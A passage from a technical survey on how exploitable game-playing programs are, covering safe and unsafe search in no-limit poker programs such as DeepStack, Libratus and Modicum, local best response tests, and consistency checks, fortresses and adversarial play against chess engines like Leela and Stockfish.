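Brown, Sandholm and Amos use a different remedy. When the search reaches its depth limit, the opponent chooses among several strategies for the rest of the game, and each choice gives the situation a different value. She must make the same choice in all situations she cannot tell apart. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, if she can choose among always rock, always paper and always scissors, player 1's search finds the 40–40–20 mix.

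The opponent's choices in the search have to include the replies that could exploit the player. Suppose the search lets the opponent choose only between the 40–40–20 mix and always paper. It then rejects always rock, but it accepts always scissors, which breaks even against the mix and beats paper. In the real game, the opponent can answer with rock and win 2 every time. More iterations would not reveal the problem, because the search does not include that reply.

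Brown and colleagues prove that the method can find an unexploitable strategy if the opponent can choose any fixed plan for the rest of the game. The proof assumes that the program has played perfectly up to this point and knows what each of the opponent's plans would earn against perfect play after the depth limit. If the search starts partway through a hand, the program also needs the correct values of the opponent's hands at that point, for the same reason as in re-solving.

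Real programs can only approximate this. Modicum, the hold'em program that Brown and colleagues built, uses its blueprint in place of perfect play and gives the opponent a choice of ten strategies at the end of the first betting round and four at the end of the second. The four are the blueprint and three versions of it, one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. The list of ten starts with the blueprint. The developers then solve the first round, add a strong reply to that solution to the list, and repeat.

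Even a short list of strategies gives the opponent many options, because she chooses from it separately for each hand and situation she can tell apart. With ten strategies and 100 such cases, she has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. In a small form of hold'em, searching with only one strategy left the program more exploitable than rounding an unexpected bet to a size in the blueprint. With 16 strategies, the program was almost as hard to exploit as if the blueprint had included the bet.

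This method also takes much less computation to prepare. Modicum needed about 700 processor-core hours, compared with more than a million for DeepStack, whose network must learn the values for every possible pair of ranges. Modicum can calculate the values at the depth limit once instead of on every iteration. But it calculates them as if it will follow its blueprint for the rest of the hand, so they are reliable only if the blueprint is already close to unexploitable.

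## Measured exploitability of poker programs that search

A simple attack won more than three big blinds per hand from each of four competition programs that played strategies computed in advance, but it lost to DeepStack, which recomputes its strategy at every decision. Neither result gives a program's true exploitability. In smaller forms of hold'em, where researchers have measured exploitability exactly, search usually reduced it a lot, but one unsafe search raised it almost tenfold.

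### Thousandths of a big blind per hand

Poker winnings depend on the stakes, so researchers measure them in milli-big-blinds (mbb), or thousandths of a big blind, per hand. In the competition format, each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips and the big blind is 100 chips, so one mbb is a tenth of a chip. Moravčík and colleagues report that professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb per hand sizable.

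A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb per hand in the big blind and 500 in the small blind, an average of 750. A program with an exploitability above 750 would do better against its worst-case opponent by folding every hand.

### How local best response works

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response (LBR) as a quick way to find a lower bound on exploitability. LBR never sees the program's cards, but it can look up how the program would act with any hand. It plays as follows:

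1. At the start, it treats every hand the program could hold as equally likely.
2. When the program acts, LBR multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would take that action with it. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. On its own turn, LBR values each option as if nobody will bet again, although the program may fold at once. It takes the option with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero.

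If w is LBR's chance of having the better hand at the end, the values are

calling: w · pot − (1 − w) · cost of calling

raising by a: f · pot + (1 − f) · [w′ · (pot + a) − (1 − w′) · (cost of calling + a)]

where f is the chance that the program folds to the raise, and w′ is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. Suppose the pot holds 200 chips, calling costs 100, and w is 0.4. Calling is then worth 0.4 · 200 − 0.6 · 100 = 20 chips. If a raise of 300 makes the program fold half the time and leaves LBR a 30% chance against the remaining hands, it is worth 100 + 0.5 · (150 − 280) = 35, so LBR raises.

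Since LBR plays legal poker, it cannot win more on average than a true best response, but it can win much less. Lisý and Bowling show this with a player who always calls. The best reply is to wait until all the cards are on the table and then bet everything with the better half of hands. Those bets win three-quarters of the time, so with 200 big blinds at stake the average gain is

½ · (¾ − ¼) · 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

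LBR won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was more likely than not to win, before later cards could change its chances. When the researchers made it call through the first two of the four betting rounds, it won 49. Looking further ahead could also improve LBR but would take much more computation, and the result would still be a lower bound on exploitability.

The test can still be run on a program that searches during play. A program that solves subgames finds a strategy for all its possible hands at once, so when solving subgames takes up most of the computation, testing n bet sizes takes roughly n + 1 times as much computation as playing the hand normally.

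### Precomputed strategies lose more than folding

The table shows how much LBR won, in mbb per hand, from three competition programs, a test program called Full Cards, and DeepStack. A negative number means LBR lost. The competition programs are the University of Alberta's Hyperborean from 2014, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. Except in the first row, LBR had to check or call until it reached the round shown.

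| LBR's options | Hyperborean | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in every round | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 | −428 |
| From round 3: fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 | −383 |
| From round 3: 56 bet sizes | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 | −775 |
| Round 2: 56 bet sizes; then fold or call | 983 | 1,227 | 847 | 1,008 | −602 |

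LBR's best result against each competition program was more than four times the 750 mbb per hand that a program would lose by folding every hand. Lisý and Bowling are 97.5% confident that the exploitability of every competition program they tested, including a 2013 version of Hyperborean, is above 3,180 mbb per hand. These weaknesses were not visible in match results. The top three programs of 2016 beat one another by less than 24 mbb per hand, and Act1 lost to Slumbot even though Act1 was harder for LBR to exploit.

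Most of the losses came from treating similar hands as identical. When LBR used only bets in Hyperborean's blueprint, it still won 4,789 mbb from the 2014 version. Hyperborean did not round any bets in those games, so rounding could not have caused those losses.

Full Cards removes this source of error by distinguishing every hand, but its blueprint includes only two bets, pot-sized and all-in. It also plays with 100 big blinds instead of 200. LBR could not win when limited to those two bets, but it won 2,403 mbb when allowed 56 sizes, because Full Cards had to round the sizes missing from its blueprint. Choosing at random between nearby sizes when rounding reduced the loss only to 1,981 mbb.

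### DeepStack against the same attack

LBR lost to DeepStack under all four settings, with 95% margins of error between 87 and 255 mbb. The third row gives the clearest comparison with Full Cards. Unfamiliar bets made Full Cards lose heavily, but they did not help LBR against DeepStack, which never has to round a bet.

The last row covers the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on its value network because its search does not reach the end of the hand. If the network made large errors that a simple attack could exploit, this test had a good chance of revealing them.

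These results are strong evidence that DeepStack lacks the weaknesses that made the competition programs lose thousands of mbb, but much weaker evidence that its exploitability is close to zero. When Full Cards and its attacker both used only the bets in Full Cards' blueprint, LBR lost 536 mbb per hand, although a true best response won 90. LBR's losses to DeepStack are of a similar size, so they do not rule out an exploitability that professionals would consider large. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search than the one that exploited the older programs.

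LBR also does not learn from its losses. In this way it is more like the hand-written attacks on KataGo than an adversary that trains for a million games, and those attacks missed the weakness that the cyclic adversary found. Timbers and colleagues found that LBR won considerably less than a trained attacker in limit hold'em, even against a player who acts at random.

The same tests are weak evidence about how much search DeepStack needs. Moravčík and colleagues compared three sets of bets for DeepStack to consider at the start of its search. LBR lost 479, 383 and 406 mbb, with margins of error above 200, so the differences could easily be noise. Even precise measurements would not settle the question, because the amount an unsuccessful attacker loses does not measure exploitability.

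Widening the search improved the estimated values slowly. In 100 random situations from the final betting round, a tree with only pot-sized and all-in bets had about 61,000 decision points, and its estimates had an average total error of 25.5 mbb compared with those from a larger and longer calculation. Adding bets of half and twice the pot made the tree almost six times as large but reduced the error only to 21.0 mbb.

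DeepStack also beat human professionals, winning an estimated 486 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands against 33 players. The players had a few weeks and at most 3,000 hands each, which gave them little chance to find a subtle flaw.

### Exact measurements in smaller games

Brown and Sandholm avoided the limits of LBR by using forms of no-limit hold'em small enough to compute an exact best response. Flop hold'em ends after the second betting round, and turn hold'em adds a third. They tested a small and a large version of flop hold'em, with different sets of allowed bets. For each game they prepared several blueprints, which grouped the possible card combinations into between 200 and 30,000 "buckets" and treated all combinations in a bucket alike.

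Search then solved the subgame without grouping any hands, after the flop or turn cards were dealt. The table gives the resulting exploitability in mbb per hand for the coarsest and finest blueprints in each game.

| Method | Small flop, 200 buckets | Small flop, 30,000 | Large flop, 200 | Large flop, 30,000 | Turn, 200 | Turn, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | 88.7 | 9.13 | 283.7 | 41.4 | 684.6 | 345.5 |
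| Unsafe solving | 14.7 | 0.55 | 65.6 | 396.8 | 130.4 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving | 60.2 | 5.41 | 179.6 | 23.1 | 454.9 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 30.1 | 4.34 | 134.7 | 19.5 | 427.6 | 234.4 |
| Reach with maxmargin | 29.9 | 4.15 | 134.0 | 18.8 | 424.4 | 233.5 |
| Reach with maxmargin, gifts not shared | 24.9 | 2.59 | 130.3 | 16.4 | 333.4 | 175.5 |
| Estimated values | 11.7 | 2.42 | 52.6 | 30.1 | 120.6 | 76.4 |
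| Estimated values, varied randomly | 10.4 | 3.43 | 49.6 | 10.5 | 119.4 | 74.4 |
| Reach with varied estimates | 10.2 | 2.26 | 49.3 | 9.84 | 116.8 | 72.6 |
| Reach with varied estimates, gifts not shared | 9.56 | 1.73 | 49.1 | 8.78 | 113.3 | 70.7 |

The fully safe methods always helped, as their guarantees require. Across the blueprints, including those with 2,000 buckets, which the table leaves out, re-solving cut exploitability by 27% to 52% and maxmargin by 32% to 66%. But in eight of the nine tests, unsafe solving, which lacks these guarantees, produced a less exploitable strategy than re-solving, maxmargin or the fully safe reach method.

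The ninth test is the large flop game with 30,000 buckets. Unsafe solving raised exploitability there from 41.4 to 396.8 mbb, although it cut exploitability by more than three-quarters in the same game with the coarsest blueprint. The resulting strategy was worse even though the blueprint was better. Brown and Sandholm treat this as an example of how variable unsafe solving is, but they don't give a specific cause. Testing only with the coarser blueprints would not have revealed the problem.

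Reach solving barely improved on maxmargin when it shared gifts safely. A gift is the value the opponent gave up by entering the subgame, and because the flop games have 1,755 possible flops, each subgame receives only a small part of it. Many subgames cannot use their share, while others could use more, so Brown and Sandholm tried multiplying the gifts by the number of possible flops. This weakens the guarantee, but it reduced exploitability in all nine tests. In a separate experiment, multiplying gifts by 100,000 made the strategy more exploitable than maxmargin.

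The methods that use estimated values mostly had the lowest exploitability. Although they have no strict guarantee, they were never more exploitable than the blueprint in these tests. Results were again poor in the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, where estimates alone gave 30.1 mbb, compared with 23.1 for ordinary re-solving. Letting the estimates vary randomly reduced this to 10.5, which supports the idea that the solver had relied too heavily on inexact estimates.

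In turn hold'em, the choice of search method affected exploitability more than the quality of the blueprint did. Re-solving from the 200-bucket blueprint left exploitability at 454.9 mbb, higher than the 345.5 mbb of the 20,000-bucket blueprint without search. With the same 200-bucket blueprint, the best estimate-based method lowered exploitability to 113.3 mbb. A finer blueprint still helped every method.

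All these figures are for small games with few allowed bets and do not carry over to full hold'em. They do allow a fair comparison of the methods, because each is an exact calculation rather than a record of one attacker's success.

### Unfamiliar bets and Libratus

Brown and Sandholm used another version of flop hold'em to measure how well search handles a bet that is missing from the blueprint. The opponent could bet half, three-quarters or all of the pot. The blueprint distinguished every hand but left out the three-quarters-pot bet.

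Rounding that bet to one of the other sizes gave an exploitability of 1,465 mbb per hand, almost twice the cost of always folding. This was the best rounding method then available. Nested subgame solving, which computes a new strategy after each unfamiliar bet, did far better:

| Response to the missing bet | Exploitability (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Rounding | 1,465 |
| Nested re-solving | 150.2 |
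| Nested reach with maxmargin, starting before the bet | 149.2 |
| Nested unsafe solving, starting before the bet | 148.3 |
| Nested maxmargin | 122.0 |
| Nested reach with maxmargin | 119.1 |

All the methods except rounding and unsafe solving used estimated values, so none of these results has a strict guarantee. The best method reduced exploitability about twelvefold. Starting the search before the bet takes more computation and did not help. Unsafe solving showed no sign here of the failure seen in the large flop game.

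Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's program for full no-limit hold'em, used nested solving from the third betting round on. In January 2017 it beat four top specialists by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands. The match was a harder test than most because the specialists had 20 days to look for weaknesses and shared $200,000 according to their results. Brown and Sandholm did not measure Libratus's exploitability, so the evidence that it is hard to exploit comes from this match and from tests of its methods in smaller games.

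### How many replies a short search has to consider

The experiments above solved each subgame to the end of the hand. Brown and colleagues tested a search that stops at the end of the first betting round in flop hold'em, with the same three-quarter bet missing. At the stopping point, the opponent chooses among several strategies for the rest of the hand, as described earlier. The program solves the remaining game safely once the next cards appear.

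Exploitability fell as Brown and colleagues added strategies. With one strategy it was higher than with rounding, and with 16 it was nearly as low as if the blueprint had included the bet. Solving to the end of the hand would have lowered it slightly further, but those subgames were about 10,000 times larger.

This is a clear case in which a more thorough search reduces exploitability, although "more thorough" here means that the program prepares for more replies. The computation grows in proportion to the number of replies.

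Brown and colleagues then used the method in Modicum, their program for full hold'em, and played it against Slumbot and Baby Tartanian8, which won the 2016 competition. The table gives Modicum's winnings in mbb per hand, with 95% margins of error.

| Modicum's search | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| None (blueprint only) | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| One continuation for the opponent | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
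| Several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Searching with one continuation made Modicum do much better against Baby Tartanian8, even though the same shortcut had been worse than rounding in the flop experiment. These results come from different games, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they illustrate how search can improve match results without necessarily making a program safe against an opponent who adapts. Brown and colleagues think Modicum is probably far less exploitable than the two programs it beat, but they infer this from the smaller game and did not measure it in full hold'em.

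### ReBeL and *Student of Games*

DeepStack's value network learned from randomly generated poker situations. ReBeL, the program in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), instead learns from situations that come up in its own searches during self-play, which makes it more like AlphaZero.

ReBeL also makes search safe in an unusual way. It solves a subgame with CFR, whose strategy changes from one iteration to the next, then picks an iteration at random and acts as if both players had used that iteration's strategies. In the modified rock-paper-scissors from earlier, a single search may lead ReBeL to play rock every time. This is harmless if it happens in only 40% of searches, because the opponent cannot tell which iteration ReBeL picked. The method needs no gadget game, but its guarantee depends on an accurate value network and enough iterations.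 According to the paper, all earlier competitive programs that searched had used unsafe search at least in part.

The exact test used turn endgame hold'em, in which both players automatically check or call through the first two betting rounds. For one set of four shared cards, ReBeL reached the exploitability that CFR achieves after about 125 iterations on the entire game. Leading poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations, so this result is respectable but near the low end. With a value network trained on random situations instead, ReBeL learned nothing useful. The experiment tracked exploitability during training, so it does not show how much ReBeL would gain from a longer search.

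*Student of Games* does vary the amount of search. Its program also learns from its own searches, but it expands the search tree gradually, much as MCTS does, and runs CFR on the growing tree. The paper measures exploitability exactly in Leduc hold'em, which uses a six-card deck, and on a small map of Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player whose position is usually hidden.

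Each search affects later ones, so to measure the program's exploitability, the researchers searched every situation in order from the start of the game and combined the results into one complete strategy. They repeated this with 50 random seeds and reported the lowest, average and highest values.

More search at play time made the program less exploitable with the same network, and so did more training. This is the most direct evidence in hidden-information games that more search can reduce exploitability when the method is sound. The paper contrasts the program with ones that play a learned strategy without searching, and so cannot use extra time during play to refine it. One of these, R-NaD, reached human level in Stratego, a much larger game with hidden pieces.

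In full no-limit hold'em, the program beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb per hand and LBR by 434 ± 9, but LBR could only fold or call. Under the same restriction, LBR lost to Full Cards by 424 mbb per hand, yet it beat Full Cards by 2,403 when it could make unfamiliar bets. The program considers only four or five actions in each situation, so letting LBR make bets outside that set would have been a more informative test. DeepStack passed a test of this kind.

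On the full Scotland Yard map, Student of Games played PimBot, which had been the strongest program for the game. PimBot samples possible positions for the hidden player and runs a form of MCTS on them. This method can work well in practice, but its play does not necessarily approach an unexploitable strategy as the search gets longer. Student of Games won 55% of its games when PimBot used ten million simulations per search, and PimBot had done equally well with one million.

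## Deeper search in chess engines

Chess, like Go, has no hidden information. Two of the strongest chess engines (programs that play chess) use search to correct their mistakes in very different ways.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, with a large neural network that guides MCTS. According to *Neural Networks for Chess*, volunteers built it by adapting the Go program Leela Zero because DeepMind had not released AlphaZero. Stockfish combines a very deep alpha-beta search with a small, fast network that evaluates positions but does not suggest moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a paper on language models that play chess, cites one rating list from April 2026 that put Stockfish at 3,652 Elo and Leela at 3,444. By the usual Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 77% of the points in a match against Leela.

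Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured how much each engine relies on search. Stockfish with its neural-network evaluation had to examine about 81,000 positions per move to play as well as Leela did with 400. With its older, hand-written evaluation, it needed about 4.1 million. The network therefore reduced the search Stockfish needed by a factor of about 50.

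Stockfish can correct some mistakes faster than Leela because Leela averages its evaluations and Stockfish does not. *Chess AI* (2021) compares the two on Plaskett's Puzzle, a position with a surprising solution. Stockfish found the solution after examining nearly 1.9 billion positions. Leela did worse, mainly because it chose the wrong lines to search deeply.

Stockfish can also overlook a good move because it saves time by searching unpromising moves less deeply or skipping them. Crystal, an engine derived from Stockfish, is designed to reduce these blind spots.

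### Evaluations that contradict each other

Nobody knows the correct value of most chess positions, so Fluri and colleagues looked for pairs of evaluations that cannot both be right. They used four tests:

- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Recommended move:** the evaluation should hardly change when the engine plays the move it thinks is best.
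- **Mirroring:** giving White's position to Black and Black's to White should leave the evaluation the same for the player in each situation.
- **Board transformation:** if there are no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.

The first three tests used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. The last test used 200,000 random positions in which both players had the same four pieces. Leela examined 400 positions in each search and gave evaluations from −1 for a certain loss, through 0 for a draw, to 1 for a certain win. The table shows how often two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

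| Test | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

A difference of 0.5 is half the gap between a draw and a win. Differences that large were rare, occurring in 0.03% of 400,000 positions, or about 120. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. When it searched the same amount from the position after that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

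Fluri and colleagues then repeated the recommended-move test with different amounts of search:

| Positions per search | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0% |

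Searching the first hundred positions made by far the biggest difference. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 positions, reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of contradiction counted. That is a reduction of 31% to 47% for each doubling of search.

Fluri and colleagues call this improvement slow, but it looks fast compared with the strongest cyclic attacks in Go, where each doubling of search reduced the adversary's odds of winning by only about a fifth. But the two rates measure different things, since the chess test counts errors in positions from ordinary games, where the players were not trying to confuse Leela.

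The researchers used a genetic algorithm to test whether a deliberate search would find more errors than random sampling. It started with 1,000 random positions without pawns, kept those whose evaluation changed most when the board was rotated by 180 degrees, and combined and altered them to produce new candidates. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.75 in 0.08% to 0.2% of the candidates across three runs, compared with 0.01% of a random sample. Leela's error rate in random positions is therefore a poor guide to how many errors an attacker could find.

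Stockfish's evaluations contradicted each other by more than 0.5 in about 1% of the recommended-move tests, but its figures are not comparable with Leela's. Leela reports a certain win only when it has found a forced checkmate, whereas Stockfish reports one whenever a win is likely enough, which exaggerates the differences between its evaluations.

Comparing Stockfish with itself avoids this problem. Increasing the search from 81,000 positions to 4.1 million reduced the rate of recommended-move contradictions above 0.5 from 1.2% to 0.2%. For board transformations, the rate fell from 6.9% to 0.4%. (One passage in the paper gives the larger search as 1.4 million positions.) Both searches used the same hand-written evaluation, so the improvement came from the larger search.

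These tests can miss an error that the engine makes consistently. If Leela evaluates a drawn position as winning, and still does so after its recommended move and with the board mirrored, it passes the tests. Fortresses, discussed below, can produce this kind of error.

### Grandmaster strength without search

Chess networks have become strong enough to beat most people without searching. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, so that a single evaluation would approximate the result of a long search. The largest network has 270 million parameters and reached a blitz rating of 2,895 on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

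The network still did not fully match Stockfish 16, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether a larger one would. They claim grandmaster strength only in games against humans.

Leela's networks, playing without search, are stronger still. One of them, BT4, used only its policy output and won all five games against a human rated above 2,100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Search still adds a great deal of strength. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, put AlphaZero's policy network about 1,000 Elo points below the full program, so the network would score about 0.3% of the points in games between them.

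A network that plays without search can also err because it lacks information. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, but a network that sees only the current board, like Ruoss and colleagues' network, cannot tell whether a position has occurred before. It could repeat moves in a winning position and allow a draw. A record of the game would help, but more computation on the same board would not. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) notes that Leela's network normally receives earlier positions as part of its input.

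### Fortresses and Penrose positions

In a fortress, one player has fewer or weaker pieces but has arranged them so that the opponent cannot make progress. With correct play the game is a draw, however large the opponent's advantage looks.

A fortress is hard for search because the stronger side can move its pieces back and forth without losing anything, and the network may rate every resulting position as winning. The game is drawn after 100 half-moves (50 by each player) without a capture or a pawn move, which is a long way to search. Search can find the draw sooner through repeated positions, but the stronger side often has many ways to avoid repeating a position. Alpha-beta takes the best line for that side, so the evaluation stays high if even one line avoids a draw until the search stops.

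Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions in which a program has to judge whether the game is won, drawn or lost. These include fortresses and two positions by the physicist Roger Penrose, together with variations on them. The researchers also used 15 difficult puzzles that require several correct moves, 200 hard puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts, and 560 from Lichess. They gave each engine 2 or 20 minutes per move on 16 processor threads. The table shows the share solved.

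| Puzzles | Stockfish 15, 2 minutes | Stockfish 15, 20 minutes | Crystal, 2 minutes | Crystal, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose and fortress positions | 42.3% | 56.6% | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| Difficult multi-move puzzles | 46.7% | 51.3% | 51.8% | 53.3% |
| Enthusiasts' puzzles | 79.6% | 87.6% | 81.5% | 87.6% |
| Lichess puzzles | 99.0% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 99.9% |

Stockfish did better on every set with ten times as much search, but still misjudged more than two-fifths of the Penrose and fortress positions. Crystal, which includes code for detecting fortresses, did almost as well on these positions in two minutes as Stockfish did in 20. The near-perfect scores on the Lichess puzzles are less impressive because Stockfish had verified the solutions.

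Small changes that make no difference to a human can make a position harder for an engine. In one Penrose position, neither player can make progress, and adding another black bishop does not change this but gives the engine more moves to search. Blocking some of the pieces makes a similar position easier because the engine has fewer lines to examine. The researchers based these comments on a web version of Stockfish that was not running at full strength.

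Search can also replace one wrong answer with another. In Penrose's original position, White can draw by moving the king to a neighbouring white square, and every other move loses. AlphaZero's network evaluated the position as a win for White, but after searching, the program evaluated it as a loss. The network's policy didn't help the program choose a move because it rated all of them about equally. In a similar position, search corrected the network's evaluation from a win to a draw.

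Leela has had the same trouble. In a 2021 study that Zahavy and colleagues describe, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several of its networks on fortresses. Even the best network failed to solve some of the positions after a million simulations. In many cases, the search had hardly explored the right move. In others, Leela found the move but did not evaluate the position as a draw.

Training on such positions helped much more than search did. Zahavy and colleagues let a smaller-scale version of AlphaZero start half of its practice games from the puzzles, without showing it the solutions. With a million simulations, its score on the Penrose and fortress positions rose from 3.6% to 96.2%, and on the difficult multi-move puzzles from 11.8% to 76.5%. (The paper describes two tolerances for a correct evaluation on the first set, so the 3.6% may not be comparable with the engines' scores.)

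The improvement carried over to close variations of the training positions but not much further. After training on 36 of the 53 positions, chosen at random, the program solved 88% of the rest. When the researchers instead held out Penrose's original position and all its variations, it solved only 12% of those. Similarly, training KataGo on rings fixed its errors with familiar kinds, but it still misjudged new ones.

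Neural networks can evaluate some fortresses correctly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network called CF-240M finds the only drawing move and evaluates the position as a draw.

### Ten players instead of one

Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether a team of different players could solve puzzles that one player misses. They trained a version of AlphaZero that contains ten players in a single network, with an extra input that selects the player. Player 0 trained only to win. The other nine also received a reward for placing their pieces differently from the most similar member of the team.

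On each puzzle, every player runs its own search, and the program uses the results to choose which player's move to play. The table compares ordinary AlphaZero with player 0, with the team's chosen answer, and with the share of puzzles that at least one player solved. Every search used 100 million simulations.

| Puzzles | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team's choice | At least one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
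| Penrose and fortress positions | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Difficult multi-move puzzles | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| Enthusiasts' puzzles | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Lichess puzzles | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |

The team's choice beat ordinary AlphaZero on all four sets, though on the first two it did no better than player 0 alone. The last column is an upper limit that the program cannot reach in a real game, because it cannot identify which player is right. Even at this limit, almost half of the Penrose and fortress positions remain unsolved.

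A team of ten runs ten searches, so part of its advantage could come from the extra computation. To test this, the researchers had player 0 search the Lichess puzzles repeatedly with different random seeds. The varied team solved more puzzles with the same number of searches, so variety helped more than repeating one player's search. However, ten separate searches are not equivalent to one search ten times as long. Both the team and its individual players solved more puzzles as the number of simulations increased.

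The players differed in ordinary games too. When the program chose a player to suit each opening, it was about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, with both using 400 simulations per move. A varied team might also be harder for a trained adversary to predict, but Zahavy and colleagues did not test this.

### Steering a game to the mistake

A misjudged position becomes an exploit only if an opponent can reach it while the engine chooses half of the moves. Composers designed many of the puzzles to confuse computers, and AlphaZero had probably never seen anything like them in self-play. The random positions from Fluri and colleagues' genetic algorithm are no easier to reach. Their middle-game positions came from real games, but the players were not trying to steer Leela into a contradiction.

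Human players have sometimes steered a game into a position that an engine misjudged. Zahavy and colleagues recount an example from the 2004 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Peter Leko. Kramnik had prepared a line that his engine evaluated as winning. Leko let an engine search the position for longer, found that his own attack would succeed, and won the game. Modern engines easily find the attack that Kramnik's missed, so more search removed this weakness.

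In 2008, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, by closing the position so that neither side could easily make progress. He offered sacrifices and induced Rybka to press too hard for a win. Such successes have become rarer as engines have improved. More recently, Nakamura used similar tactics against Mittens, a modern engine, but only drew.

As the draw suggests, an engine that mistakes a fortress for a win may only fail to win, whereas a player who loses a large ring, as KataGo does, usually loses the game. An adversary that reached a fortress in every game would only draw them all, which would not show that the engine's exploitability is above zero. To win, the adversary would have to provoke the engine into taking a risk, as Nakamura did with Rybka.

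### Is chess safer or less thoroughly attacked?

Two 2023 reviews of the weaknesses of game-playing programs, by Fluri and colleagues and by Zahavy and colleagues, cite trained attacks only on Go programs. They do not rule out a later successful attack on a chess engine. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on models that generate the moves of a game one after another. One of these attacks chooses legal moves that make the model likely to reply with an illegal one. An ordinary chess engine considers only legal moves, so this attack would not work against Leela or Stockfish.

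If chess engines are harder to exploit than KataGo, one reason may be that search reaches the punishment for a mistake sooner in chess. A checkmate or a lost queen is often only a few moves away, and it changes the evaluation greatly. The consistency tests fit this explanation, since Leela's largest contradictions disappeared from the sample of master positions when each search covered 1,600 positions.

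But short tactics in chess do not guarantee that an engine is safe from exploits, since KataGo sometimes missed traps only three moves long. Chess engines also make mistakes that take a very long search to correct, or that search may not correct at all, as Plaskett's Puzzle and fortresses show. Strong results in ordinary positions are also weak evidence of safety, as they were for KataGo.

The other possibility is that nobody has put as much effort into attacking a chess engine as into attacking KataGo. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Fluri and colleagues used 73.5 GPU-days, on different processors, for all their experiments with Leela, and tested individual evaluations rather than training an opponent. KataGo would have looked much safer if the attack on it had stopped after 73 GPU-days.

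Chess also makes such training harder. Strong programs draw so often that, to get more decisive games, Zahavy and colleagues started their matches from openings that gave one side a large advantage. An adversary might therefore learn to draw without discovering how to win.

Stockfish is also harder to attack because it has no policy network. Wang and colleagues used KataGo's policy network to predict its replies. An attacker would instead have to train a model of Stockfish's choices or run Stockfish itself at many points in the adversary's search. Leela has a policy network, so the method used against KataGo would work on it with little change.

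The evidence slightly favours the second explanation, because the consistency tests did not give an attacker control over a game and much less effort was spent on chess. Researchers could test the two explanations by training an adversary against Leela's network alone and then against longer searches, as they did with KataGo. If search resolves most chess tactics, an adversary that beats the network should stop winning once Leela uses a modest number of visits, even if the adversary continues to train. A single failed attempt would not be conclusive, since Timbers and colleagues did much better against AlphaZero in Go once they increased its search in stages.
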